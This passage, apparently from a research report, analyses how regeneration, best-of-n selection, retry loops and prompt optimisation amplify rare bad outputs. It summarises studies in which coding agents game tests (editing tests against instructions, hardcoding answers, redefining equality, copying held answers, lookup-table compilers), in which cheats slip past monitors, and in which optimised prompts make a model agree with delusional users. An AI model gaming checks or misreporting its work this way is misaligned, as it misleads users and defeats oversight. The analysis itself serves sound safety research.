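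Conversation logs are more informative about users who type their request again. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who shared their logs in return for free access. In 26.5 percent of all user messages, the user tried again with some feedback or clarification, and in 4.8 percent the user repeated the request with nothing new. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83 percent of user messages. These figures probably understate rephrasing, because the classifier counted a substantially reworded request as a new one.

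Hand labelling gives higher rates, but for a broader category that includes praise and requests for clarification as well as rephrasing and complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports such feedback in the second user message of 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 from LMSYS, where people compare models. The samples are small, but automatic labelling can miss most of the feedback. On the same kind of data, GPT-4o-mini found only about 36 percent of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

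Newer data show similar persistence. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, finds that users took active steps in 78.7 percent of the conversations where something went wrong. They corrected the model or supplied more evidence in 49.7 percent and reformulated the request in 22.3 percent. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) reports a reformulation rate of 44.4 percent for chat in the design tool Adobe Express in August 2026. Most of those users were steering more than rejecting, since they wanted to adjust a design they had already seen ("make it bluer").

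Most counts of re-asking include only repeats within a single conversation. The repeat-prompt rate in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), for example, compares each prompt only with earlier ones in the same chat. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) instead linked each story prompt in WildChat to the most similar earlier prompt in its cluster of related prompts. For 94.2 percent of the prompts that had an earlier match, the match was in a different conversation. People who write stories may open new chats more often than people with medical questions, but the result suggests that counts within a single chat can miss most re-asking.

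Ratings and shared conversations do not supply the missing data. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6 percent of about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots between April 2023 and October 2025. It does not record regeneration, so a reader cannot tell whether an answer was the first or the twentieth. The conversations are also a selected sample, since Yan and colleagues expect people to share the ones they find successful, interesting or novel.

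Liu and colleagues also found in the logs that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting users' own evaluations, one participant sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5 but noted that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe or true, and for some requests it may be evidence of harm.

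### Selection the user cannot see

A company can also select among replies before showing any of them. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested this on Chai in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. For each message, the server generated four replies with a 6-billion-parameter model, scored them with a smaller reward model, and showed the user only the highest-scoring one (best-of-4). The reward model had learned from users' behaviour. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the conversation continued and the user did not retry it.

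Over thirty days, that version raised user retention by 30 percent compared with showing a single unselected reply, and reduced retries by about 8 percent. Drawing eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 7 percent. Irvine and colleagues kept the number at four because more draws cost more and made users wait. An extra second of delay alone shortened conversations by 3 percent. They also proposed using the reward model to retrain the chatbot, which would carry the selection into the model.

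Four hidden draws can raise the probability of a bad reply at most fourfold. If users accept 80 percent of the answers they see, the limit rises to fivefold. The increase could be much larger for the frightened user. If the reward model also favours reassurance, each displayed answer is picked from four draws and calls the mole harmless 19 percent of the time. Four displayed answers involve sixteen draws, so the chance that at least one calls the mole harmless is 56 percent. A tester would measure 5 percent by querying the underlying model and 19 percent by using the app.

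More recent products also do parallel work behind a single request. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several ideas at once and can combine them, and xAI released Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on one question before it answers. The n-fold ceiling does not cover systems that merge drafts, so the rate for those systems has to come from tests of the finished product.

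### Exposure without selection

A model with many users gives many bad answers even when nobody selects among them. If a million people each ask about a bleeding mole once and keep the first answer, about 50,000 receive false reassurance, although the rate is still 5 percent per answer.

Suppose that 1,000 people regenerate until they hear that the mole is harmless. All of them end up falsely reassured. Together they make about 20,000 calls, so the 1,000 bad answers are again 5 percent of the total. A company that monitors a random sample of all its calls would see the same rate in both groups. To see the difference, it would have to record which answer each user kept.

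An average over all users can also hide a small group of determined ones. If 2 percent of users regenerate without limit and everyone else keeps the first answer, 6.9 percent of kept answers are false reassurance, and the 2 percent receive 29 percent of those false reassurances. Exposure can also turn into selection later, for example when someone posts the most alarming of thousands of answers and readers take it for typical.

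### Whether the user's choice settles the matter

Users who choose to regenerate an answer twenty times bear some responsibility for the result. Someone who has read nineteen recommendations to see a doctor has had far more warning than someone who was reassured on the first try. If they understand that the answers vary at random, and if only they will bear the consequences, much of the responsibility for relying on the twentieth answer is theirs.

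The argument is weaker when the user believes that regenerating corrects mistakes, which is a natural reading of a "try again" button. It is weaker still for a child or someone too anxious to judge well, and it fails for selection on the server, which the user never chose. It also doesn't cover harm to other people. The user might send the reassuring answer to a sister with a similar mole, who would see that confident answer without the nineteen warnings.

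Even when the user is fully responsible, the answer they kept had more than a 5 percent chance of being reassuring. It is also weaker evidence than a single answer would be. Suppose the model calls a mole harmless in 60 percent of answers when the description fits a harmless cause, and in 5 percent when it fits a dangerous one. A single reassuring answer is then 12 times as likely in the harmless case. If the sister knows that the user would have tried up to four times, the ratio falls to about 5, and with up to twenty tries it falls to 1.6. With unlimited tries, a reassuring answer was certain to appear in either case, so it gives her no evidence about the mole.

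## Retrying until a check passes

A program that retries until a check passes selects outputs as the user with the bleeding mole does, but it uses a test suite, a second model or a human reviewer instead of a wish for reassurance. Retries are popular because they can turn a model that seldom succeeds into a system that usually does. They also multiply the chance of returning a bad output that the check accepts, by a factor that grows as the task gets harder.

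### What the loop delivers

Suppose a program calls the imitator up to k times with the same prompt. It delivers the first output that the check accepts, and delivers nothing if all k calls fail. As before, A is the set of accepted outputs and p = μ(A) is the acceptance rate. The program delivers a particular output y in A on call i if the first i − 1 calls fail, which has probability (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹, and call i then produces y, which has probability μ(y). Adding up over the k calls gives

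$$\pi(y) \;=\; \mu(y)\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p)^{i-1} \;=\; \mu(y)\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}.$$

The program delivers something with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Dividing by that probability gives the distribution of the work that actually arrives:

$$\pi(y \mid \text{delivered}) \;=\; \frac{\mu(y)}{p}.$$

The cap k has dropped out. Delivered work follows the imitator's own distribution, conditioned on passing the check, whether the program may call the model once or a thousand times. (Its KL divergence from the imitator is log(1/p).)

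The cap does matter if tasks that end without an accepted output also count. With an acceptance rate of p and a cap of k calls, each accepted output is then (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p times as likely as in a single call. This factor never exceeds k or 1/p, and is at least 63 percent of the smaller of the two. With an acceptance rate of 1 percent, a cap of 10 gives a factor of 9.6, and a cap of 1,000 gives practically 100. So a cap limits the risk only while it is small compared with 1/p, and it does so by leaving tasks unfinished, which doesn't lower the risk among the finished ones.

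### How a rare cheat becomes common

A *false pass* is an output that the check accepts although it is wrong or harmful. For example, on a hard coding task, 0.9 percent of calls might solve the problem, 0.1 percent might cheat the test (such as by writing the expected answers into the code), and the rest might fail. The program discards the 99 percent of calls that fail, so cheating rises from 0.1 percent of calls to 10 percent of delivered work. The share of tasks that end with a cheat is 0.1 percent with a cap of one call, 6.3 percent with a cap of 100, and 10 percent with no cap.

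A stricter check can make this worse. If the tests also rejected half of the correct solutions but still accepted every cheat, cheats would rise from 10 to 18 percent of deliveries.

Real workloads mix hard tasks with easy ones. Suppose half of a company's tasks are like the one above. On the other half, 90 percent of calls pass, and 0.1 percent of those passes are cheats.

| Cap on calls | Hard tasks delivered | Easy tasks delivered | Cheating share of all deliveries |
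|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 3.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 5% |

At every cap, 10 percent of deliveries on hard tasks are cheats, compared with 0.1 percent on easy tasks. The overall share rises with the cap because more hard tasks end with a delivery instead of nothing. Raising the cap from 1 to 100 increases the share of tasks finished from 46 to 82 percent, but a manager may not notice that the share of cheats among finished tasks has grown nineteenfold.

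In this mix, the chance that a passing output is a cheat depends heavily on how many attempts the task needed. Cheats make up 0.2 percent of the outputs that pass on the first call and 9.9 percent of those that pass on the fifth, because almost every easy task has finished by then.

### What experiments with tests have found

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how false passes limit retry loops. As the check, they used the tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They then used the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to find which accepted programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

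Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. As the formula shows, retries cannot reduce this share, so it limits the loop's accuracy. Even with unlimited retries, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single call to GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study.

The false passes that Stroebl and colleagues inspected by hand looked like ordinary mistakes. In one exercise, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also rounded each number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. A retry loop is just as likely to select a program like this as one written to cheat the tests, if both pass.

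They then asked how many tries are best if a correct program earns 1, a false pass carries a penalty, and calls are free. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

A simple model in the paper's appendix explains why the best number of tries is so low. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 58 percent of tasks are easy and 42 percent are hard. A call solves an easy task 87 percent of the time and a hard one 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 16 percent of the programs that pass on the first try are wrong, as are 42 percent of those that pass on the second and 58 percent of those that pass on the third. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the loop should stop after two tries.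 If it does ten times as much harm, nobody should run the loop at all. The share of wrong programs rose more slowly for some model families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general form of the same retry formula and applies it to several kinds of check. A reanalysis of the HumanEval samples shows that *wrong* programs pass the tests more often when they come from stronger models, from 1.5 percent of the time for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, those pass rates would make 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs wrong, but only 3 percent of the strong model's.

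For safety, the pass rate of wrong outputs is the more worrying figure. A company might test a check on one model's bad outputs, find that the check stops nearly all of them, and keep using it after upgrading the model. The new model's mistakes, though rarer, may be much harder to catch. Iyengar concludes that the check needs retesting whenever the model changes.

Recent coding agents still produce many false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the repairs from the 30 best agents that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The standard benchmark hides its tests from the agents. If a loop retried against the original tests and behaved like the mixed workload above, at least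 as large a share of its delivered repairs would be wrong, because the extra repairs would come from harder tasks.

Many loops use a language model as the judge, and asking more judges does not always help. In the data Iyengar examined, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut that rate by a quarter. Majority voting helps when most judges usually spot the error, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

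### When only a cheat can pass

On some tasks no honest solution can pass the check, perhaps because someone typed the wrong expected value into a test. Any solution that passes is then a cheat, and with enough calls the loop is almost certain to return one. If each call has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a cheat, the loop has about a 99 percent chance of returning one within 5,000 calls.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks whose tests deliberately contradict the written description. Zhong and colleagues took 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, one test has the wrong expected value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any alteration that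 the original solution or an empty one could still pass. They told the agents to put the description ahead of the tests and, if a test was flawed, to stop and explain the problem. A pass therefore meant that the agent had violated the description.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting ones. On the shorter puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off version. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test, counted the test's calls to answer differently the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

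The agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent. The increase in cheating is far smaller than it would be if each submission had an independent 33 percent chance of cheating, in which case ten submissions would include at least one cheat 98 percent of the time. Agents seem to cheat readily on some tasks and hardly at all on others, so more submissions add little. The single-submission figure also includes some retrying, because an agent could run the tests many times before submitting.

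Other changes had larger effects. When the agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. On the conflicting puzzles, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at the unaltered tasks.

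Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. In the mixed workload above, cheats still make up more of the deliveries on hard tasks, even without a higher cheating rate per call, because honest passes on those tasks are so rare.

A company might add a second model to look for cheating. In these experiments, such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the puzzles and 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. This is useful if a person then looks at the flagged work. If the program instead retries after each flag, the monitor becomes part of the check, and on an impossible task everything the loop delivers is a cheat that the monitor missed.

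### Blind and informed retries

The retry formula assumes *blind* retries, in which the program sends the same prompt each time and the model knows nothing of its earlier failures. Coding agents usually make *informed* retries, in which the next prompt includes the failed code and the error message. As with a user who complains in the same chat, each attempt then has its own probability of a bad output. If xᵢ is the prompt for attempt i, and μₓ(E) is the probability of E in one call with prompt x, the ceiling of k·μ(E) becomes

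$$\pi(E) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{x_i}(E)\big],$$

where the average runs over the possible histories, and attempts that the loop never reaches count as zero. A safety test that uses only the first prompt measures one term of this sum.

The other terms can be much larger. Suppose the model cheats in 0.1 percent of calls at first, but the error message reveals the value that the test expects. Copying that value into the code is now an obvious way to pass, and the cheating rate rises to 5 percent. If no honest attempt passes, five attempts produce a cheat 19 percent of the time when the model sees the error messages, compared with at most 0.5 percent when it doesn't.

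Feedback can also steer the model towards the right answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has decided to drop empty fields from a file. A failing test that requires an empty field to keep its place corrects the mistake, whereas another random sample might repeat it. Faulty feedback steers the model just as effectively towards a wrong answer. The same work warns evaluators against showing an agent the results of hidden tests that it would not see in real use. Such an evaluation would measure the agent in the wrong contexts, so its figures for both bad outputs and success would be unreliable.

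In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured how much the failed code alone changes what a model writes. Small coding models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had up to eight retries on each of 378 Python exercises. Blind retries repeated only the original prompt. Informed retries also showed the model its failed program, with either a bare notice that it was wrong or the full test output. With the smallest model, blind retries solved 74.9 percent of the exercises, while both kinds of informed retry solved 68.8 percent. With the largest model, the difference was not significant.

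This is probably because models tend to copy what is in their prompts. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 percent of blind retries. The result shows that informed retries can differ greatly from independent draws, but it does not give their cheating rate, because Verma counted solved exercises rather than cheats and tested only small models. If a loop keeps rewriting one harmless failure, a rare cheat has fewer chances to appear than the cap on retries suggests. But if an early attempt contains a partial cheat, later attempts may keep it.

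### Users who push for a higher score

People can also act as the check, by looking at a score and asking for a better one. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, simulated such users on 34 machine-learning tasks. Each agent had to train a model and improve its score on a public set of examples, whose correct answers were in the agent's workspace. A hidden set showed whether the improvement was real. After each round, the simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one, for up to 30 rounds. Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if the agent copied the public answers into its predictions or trained on them.

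Of 1,326 runs with 13 agents, 403 were exploitative (the paper's conclusion gives 462). Exploitation occurred on all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents. The GPT models exploited the answers in 61 percent of their runs and the Claude models in 27 percent. Agents that did better on the hidden set also tended to exploit more. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score on a task about reading historical Japanese characters but scored zero on the hidden examples.

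A smaller experiment varied the user's tone, with four agents on three tasks. Agents had exploited the answers by round 5 in 3 of 12 runs when the user was polite, and in 9 of 12 when the user was demanding ("This still is not enough!!!"). On average, the first exploit came at round 20 with the polite user and round 4 with the demanding one. The agents had the same number of rounds in both conditions, so the difference comes from the context rather than the number of attempts. However, 12 runs per condition is a small sample, and an even harsher user, who swore at the agent, got early exploits in only 5 of 12 runs.

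The default instructions did not explicitly forbid using the public answers, so some agents may not have understood that the user didn't want this. An explicit ban reduced exploitation from 12 of 12 runs to 1 of 12. With a milder reminder that the answers belonged to a test set, agents still exploited them in 9 of 12 runs. A ban is an easy fix, but it only works for shortcuts the user has thought of.

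### Long tasks

When an agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, nobody reads them all, and passing tests become the main evidence that the program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. A higher pass rate on the visible tests than on the hidden ones means that the visible tests made the program look better than it was.

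Nearly all agents ended with almost perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores were about 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explains only part of the variation, because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts.

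In the most extreme case, the agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of results, which the agent had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search loop around the agent kept whichever candidate had the best score on the visible tests.

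Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. A false pass does users the same damage either way. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results could not use columns that another part had added.

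Weaker models had larger gaps in this study because most of the gap came from programs that the model could not build properly. Stronger agents exploited more in the study of pushy users because copying the public answers requires an agent that can find and use the shortcut.

More attempts did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues let agents spend 100 steps speeding up code for graphics processors. They compared the share of tasks on which the code got faster in the agents' own speed test with the share on which it got faster under a realistic workload. The gap between these shares grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100. Giving agents more thorough visible tests cut the gap for a database task from 35 to 9 points but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

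### What a perfect check leaves open

One way to avoid these problems is to use a check that makes no mistakes. The closest examples are proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as free of false passes. With no false passes, no accepted output lies in E, the set of invalid proofs, so π(E) is zero however often the program retries. An impossible task is also harmless, because the loop never delivers anything.

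However, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that perfect, general checks are rare. Most checks measure a stand-in for what people want, such as a finite set of tests or a learned score.

Even a proof checker certifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Someone has to translate the original problem into the formal language, and if the model does this on each attempt, retries select among its translations. Suppose it translates a problem correctly 95 percent of the time and then proves the result in 1 percent of those cases. In the other 5 percent, it accidentally states something easier, which it proves half the time. Retrying until the checker accepts then delivers a valid proof of the wrong statement 72 percent of the time. To prevent this, a person can settle on the formal statement before the first call and check that it matches the intended problem.

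A demanding check can still miss a whole category of errors. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. All of those programs are valid, so the suite doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues found that this compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. It passed 98 percent of their visible tests and 83 percent of the hidden ones, and almost all of the difference came from failures to reject invalid programs.

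A correct result can also come with harmful behaviour the check was never meant to cover. A program might provably sort a list and also send a copy of it to a stranger. Retries could make such programs up to 1/p times as common among deliveries as among calls, and each would still have a valid proof that it sorts correctly.

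## Automated search over prompts and programs

A retry loop's logs contain the failed calls as well as the delivered output, so anyone who reads them can count the calls and estimate the selection factor. Automated prompt search selects a prompt before deployment, and every later call uses that prompt. The pipeline's logs therefore don't show the search, and they look like the logs of a pipeline whose prompt an engineer wrote by hand in a few hours.

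A prompt search also ties every user's risk to the outcome of a single search, whereas best-of-n gives each request its own draws. Suppose that one search in a hundred ends on a prompt that makes a coding model add a harmful shortcut to every program. The rate averaged over all searches is 1 percent, but if each company runs its own search, about one company in 100 ships the shortcut in every program and the others never see it. To find the problem, the affected company would have to test the model with the prompt its search found, because ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

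### How GEPA searches

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that improves prompts by having a language model analyze its own failures. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs example tasks, a way to score answers and a budget of trial runs. It sets some of the tasks aside for validation, then works as follows.

1. The search starts with a pool that holds one short prompt.
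2. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs the model with it on a few tasks.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any text that the scorer produced, such as a compiler's error messages. It works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflection.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score does not improve, it drops the revision. Otherwise the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation task.
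5. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA looks up which prompts have the best score so far on each validation task. It ignores prompts that lead on no task or that another prompt outclasses overall, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In one case, the starting prompt was a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of a document already found. The final prompt filled most of a page. It included, for example, advice to name the wider region in the query if the question concerns that region and the summary covers a small parish within it.

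The random choice in step 5 keeps the search from getting stuck. When Agrawal and colleagues always revised the best prompt instead, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, averaged 54.9 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 61.3 percent for the full method. On six benchmarks, GEPA raised the same model's average from 45.2 to 54.9 percent, using about 1,800 to 7,100 trial runs per benchmark. A reinforcement learning method reached 48.9 percent with 24,000 runs, although it did better than GEPA on one set of competition mathematics problems.

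Prompts found with Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by 9 points, so the effects of selection can carry over from one model to another. A company that copies an optimized prompt from a public repository gets the results of someone else's search, with no trace of that search in its own records.

### Candidates fixed in advance and candidates that depend on feedback

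Suppose first that someone writes m prompts before seeing any results, and a search keeps one of them, x*. As before, μₓ(E) is the probability of the bad event in one call with prompt x. Whatever rule picks x*,

$$\mu_{x^*}(E) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_{x_i}(E) \;=\; m \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_{x_i}(E).$$

The search can therefore make E at most m times as likely as picking one of the m prompts at random would. It reaches this maximum if only one prompt can lead to E and that prompt gets the best score.

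GEPA writes each prompt using feedback on earlier ones, so it could reach far more prompts than it tries. The number of bits of feedback therefore gives an upper bound on the effect of selection, while the number of prompts tried does not.

Suppose the optimizer receives b bits in total, for example the answers to b questions of the form "did the new prompt score higher than the old one?" Now imagine the same search with coin flips in place of the real answers. With probability 2⁻ᵇ, the coin flips happen to match the real answers. The optimizer then writes the same prompts and ends with the same final one. So if the real search ends on prompt x with probability P(x), the coin-flip search does so with probability P₀(x) of at least 2⁻ᵇP(x). Averaging the risk over all possible final prompts gives

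$$\pi(E) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mu_x(E) \;\le\; 2^b \sum_x P_0(x)\,\mu_x(E) = 2^b\,\pi_0(E),$$

where π₀ is the distribution of the delivered output when the search runs on coin flips.

Twenty yes-or-no comparisons therefore allow a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. If the candidates were fixed in advance, the same comparisons would cover one starting prompt and twenty alternatives, so the factor would be at most 21.

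A search can reach the higher ceiling only if small steps towards the bad prompt also raise the score. Suppose a prompt has twenty independent choices, such as a formal or informal tone, and only one of the roughly one million combinations makes the model write the shortcut. If each choice in that combination raises the score a little, twenty comparisons are enough to find it. But if the score rises only when all twenty choices are in place, the comparisons can't guide the search, which then has about a twenty in a million chance of finding the combination. Large factors are therefore most likely for harms such as flattery or overconfidence, where slightly more of the behaviour raises the reward slightly.

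For GEPA the ceiling is far too high to be useful. The optimizer reads whole answers and error messages, and a hundred-word message can carry several hundred bits. If the coin-flip search would produce E once in a million times, the ceiling passes 100 percent after twenty bits, so it stops constraining the search the first time the optimizer reads its results. The ceiling could still help a team whose optimizer learns only which of two prompts won, because five such comparisons can make E at most 32 times as likely as it is under the coin-flip search.

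The coin-flip search also carries risk, depending on what the optimizer tends to write, and the bound limits only what the scorer's feedback adds to that risk. For example, an optimizer instructed to exploit the scorer might write harmful prompts even when the feedback is random.

### What the search finds when the score is flawed

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three environments whose scores reward the wrong behaviour. They define *hacking* as a model raising its score by doing something its developers do not want. They also measured "true reward" separately, using criteria closer to what the developers want.

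In the first environment, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions. Half came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a snippet of code that seemed to come from the grading software, and the score rewarded the hinted answer. In the second, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether the new streetlights were spying on them. Summaries of past chats showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically, and the score rewarded agreement with trusting users and a sensible reply to sceptical ones. In the third, the model had to link two words through a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words belongs to the same set phrase, then list possible flaws in its answer. The grader read that list, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

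Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, did the tasks. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each served in turn as the optimizer that rewrote its prompt.

GEPA generally increased hacking and reduced true reward. With the highest-scoring prompts, the model hacked in 92 to 100 percent of the cases where hacking was possible. The one for the word game included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." The one for the delusional users had separate scripts for believers and sceptics. A user of such a system would see only a normal reply from a single call.

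However, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimizer to look for hacks in three of their four versions of GEPA, because the optimizers seemed to avoid suggesting them. Some versions also showed the optimizer answers from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. Without either kind of help, the optimizers still found the hack readily on the hinted questions, but in each of the other two environments, only one of nine runs produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60 percent. The headline rates therefore describe what a search can find when it is set up to break the scorer. An ordinary company's search would probably find such prompts less often, at least while optimizer models still tend to avoid writing them.

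The experiment tested whether a reader could spot the problem. A language model judge read each optimized prompt and decided whether it stated the hack. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same open model by reinforcement learning on the same scores, and had the judge read the reasoning the trained models wrote before answering. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with the judges 88 percent of the time.

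In the word game, at similarly high hacking rates, the judge found the hack in the prompt for 93 percent of hacked answers when the optimizer had been looking for hacks, and for 32 percent (from a single run) when it had not. The trained models' reasoning revealed the hack in only 1 percent of cases. Prompts also revealed the hack more often than reasoning did in the other two environments, though the size of the gap depended on the judge. In the environment with delusional users, a newer model reading the same reasoning more strictly would have raised the trained models' figure from 45 to about 75 percent.

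Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that need no reasoning, for which written reasoning is least informative. They do not expect prompts to have the same advantage for complex exploits, such as those in coding tasks, which a model often has to plan in writing.

They then had Gemini 3 Pro delete only the parts of each prompt that encouraged the hack. In one prompt for the delusional users, it removed the script for believers, so that all users were treated as sceptics had been. Hacking fell and true reward rose in all three environments. The table gives the averages for the word game.

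| Optimized prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA left it | 47% | 0.39 |
| After deletions by an editor who knew the hack | 25% | 0.49 |
| After deletions by an editor with only a general definition of hacking | 43% | 0.41 |

The editor with the general definition made little difference because it did not classify lines such as "Do NOT include critique" as exploits. It could not identify them without the information that every user in this environment asks for a critique. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. An auditor therefore needs to know what users will ask as well as what the prompt contains.

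### Programs that fit the test

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured what the same kind of search does when nobody asks it to look for exploits. Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors on 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model received the current best program with its test results and wrote a new one, and the loop kept the faster of the two on a few test settings, such as particular problem sizes. The task descriptions required programs that worked for other settings too. After each search, Gallego ran the winner once on a *held-out* setting, one the loop had never used.

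Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5 percent faster than the starting one on the test settings. On the held-out setting, 16 of these 53 programs fell short of that gain or gave wrong results. The table shows the audit's findings, with speeds as multiples of the starting program's.

| Cause of failure | Programs | Speed on test settings, in one example | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
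| Fast code for the test settings, neglected code for others | 9 | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| Errors in code that the tests never ran | 2 | 36.5 | wrong results |
| A method suited only to the test data or sizes | 3 | 6.9 | 1.02 |
| No room for a speed-up on the held-out setting | 2 | 1.4 | 1.01 |

The last two programs were real improvements, so 14 of the 53 wins were misleading. A language model graded the programs, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second model, which did not see those grades, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases and agreed on whether the program was gamed or benign in 18.

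The models sometimes exploited the tests knowingly. GPT-5.5 justified one special case by writing "since the benchmark sizes are already known". But selection also produced overfitting to the tests without any such plan. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine and doubled the program's speed in the tested mode. The loop measured only that mode, so it kept the rewrite. In the held-out mode, the program used the routine five times as often, overloaded the processor's fast memory and ran at a third of its original speed. Opus had not mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning.

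The overall failure rate depends on both the programs the models wrote and how the loop selected among them. A matching search that kept programs at random would separate the two effects, as the coin-flip search does in the bound above. Each combination of model and task also had only one search, on one type of chip. When Gallego repeated the search behind the first row of the table, Opus found a different shortcut with almost the same loss on the held-out setting, but another of its wins did not recur.

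#### When the held-out setting leaks

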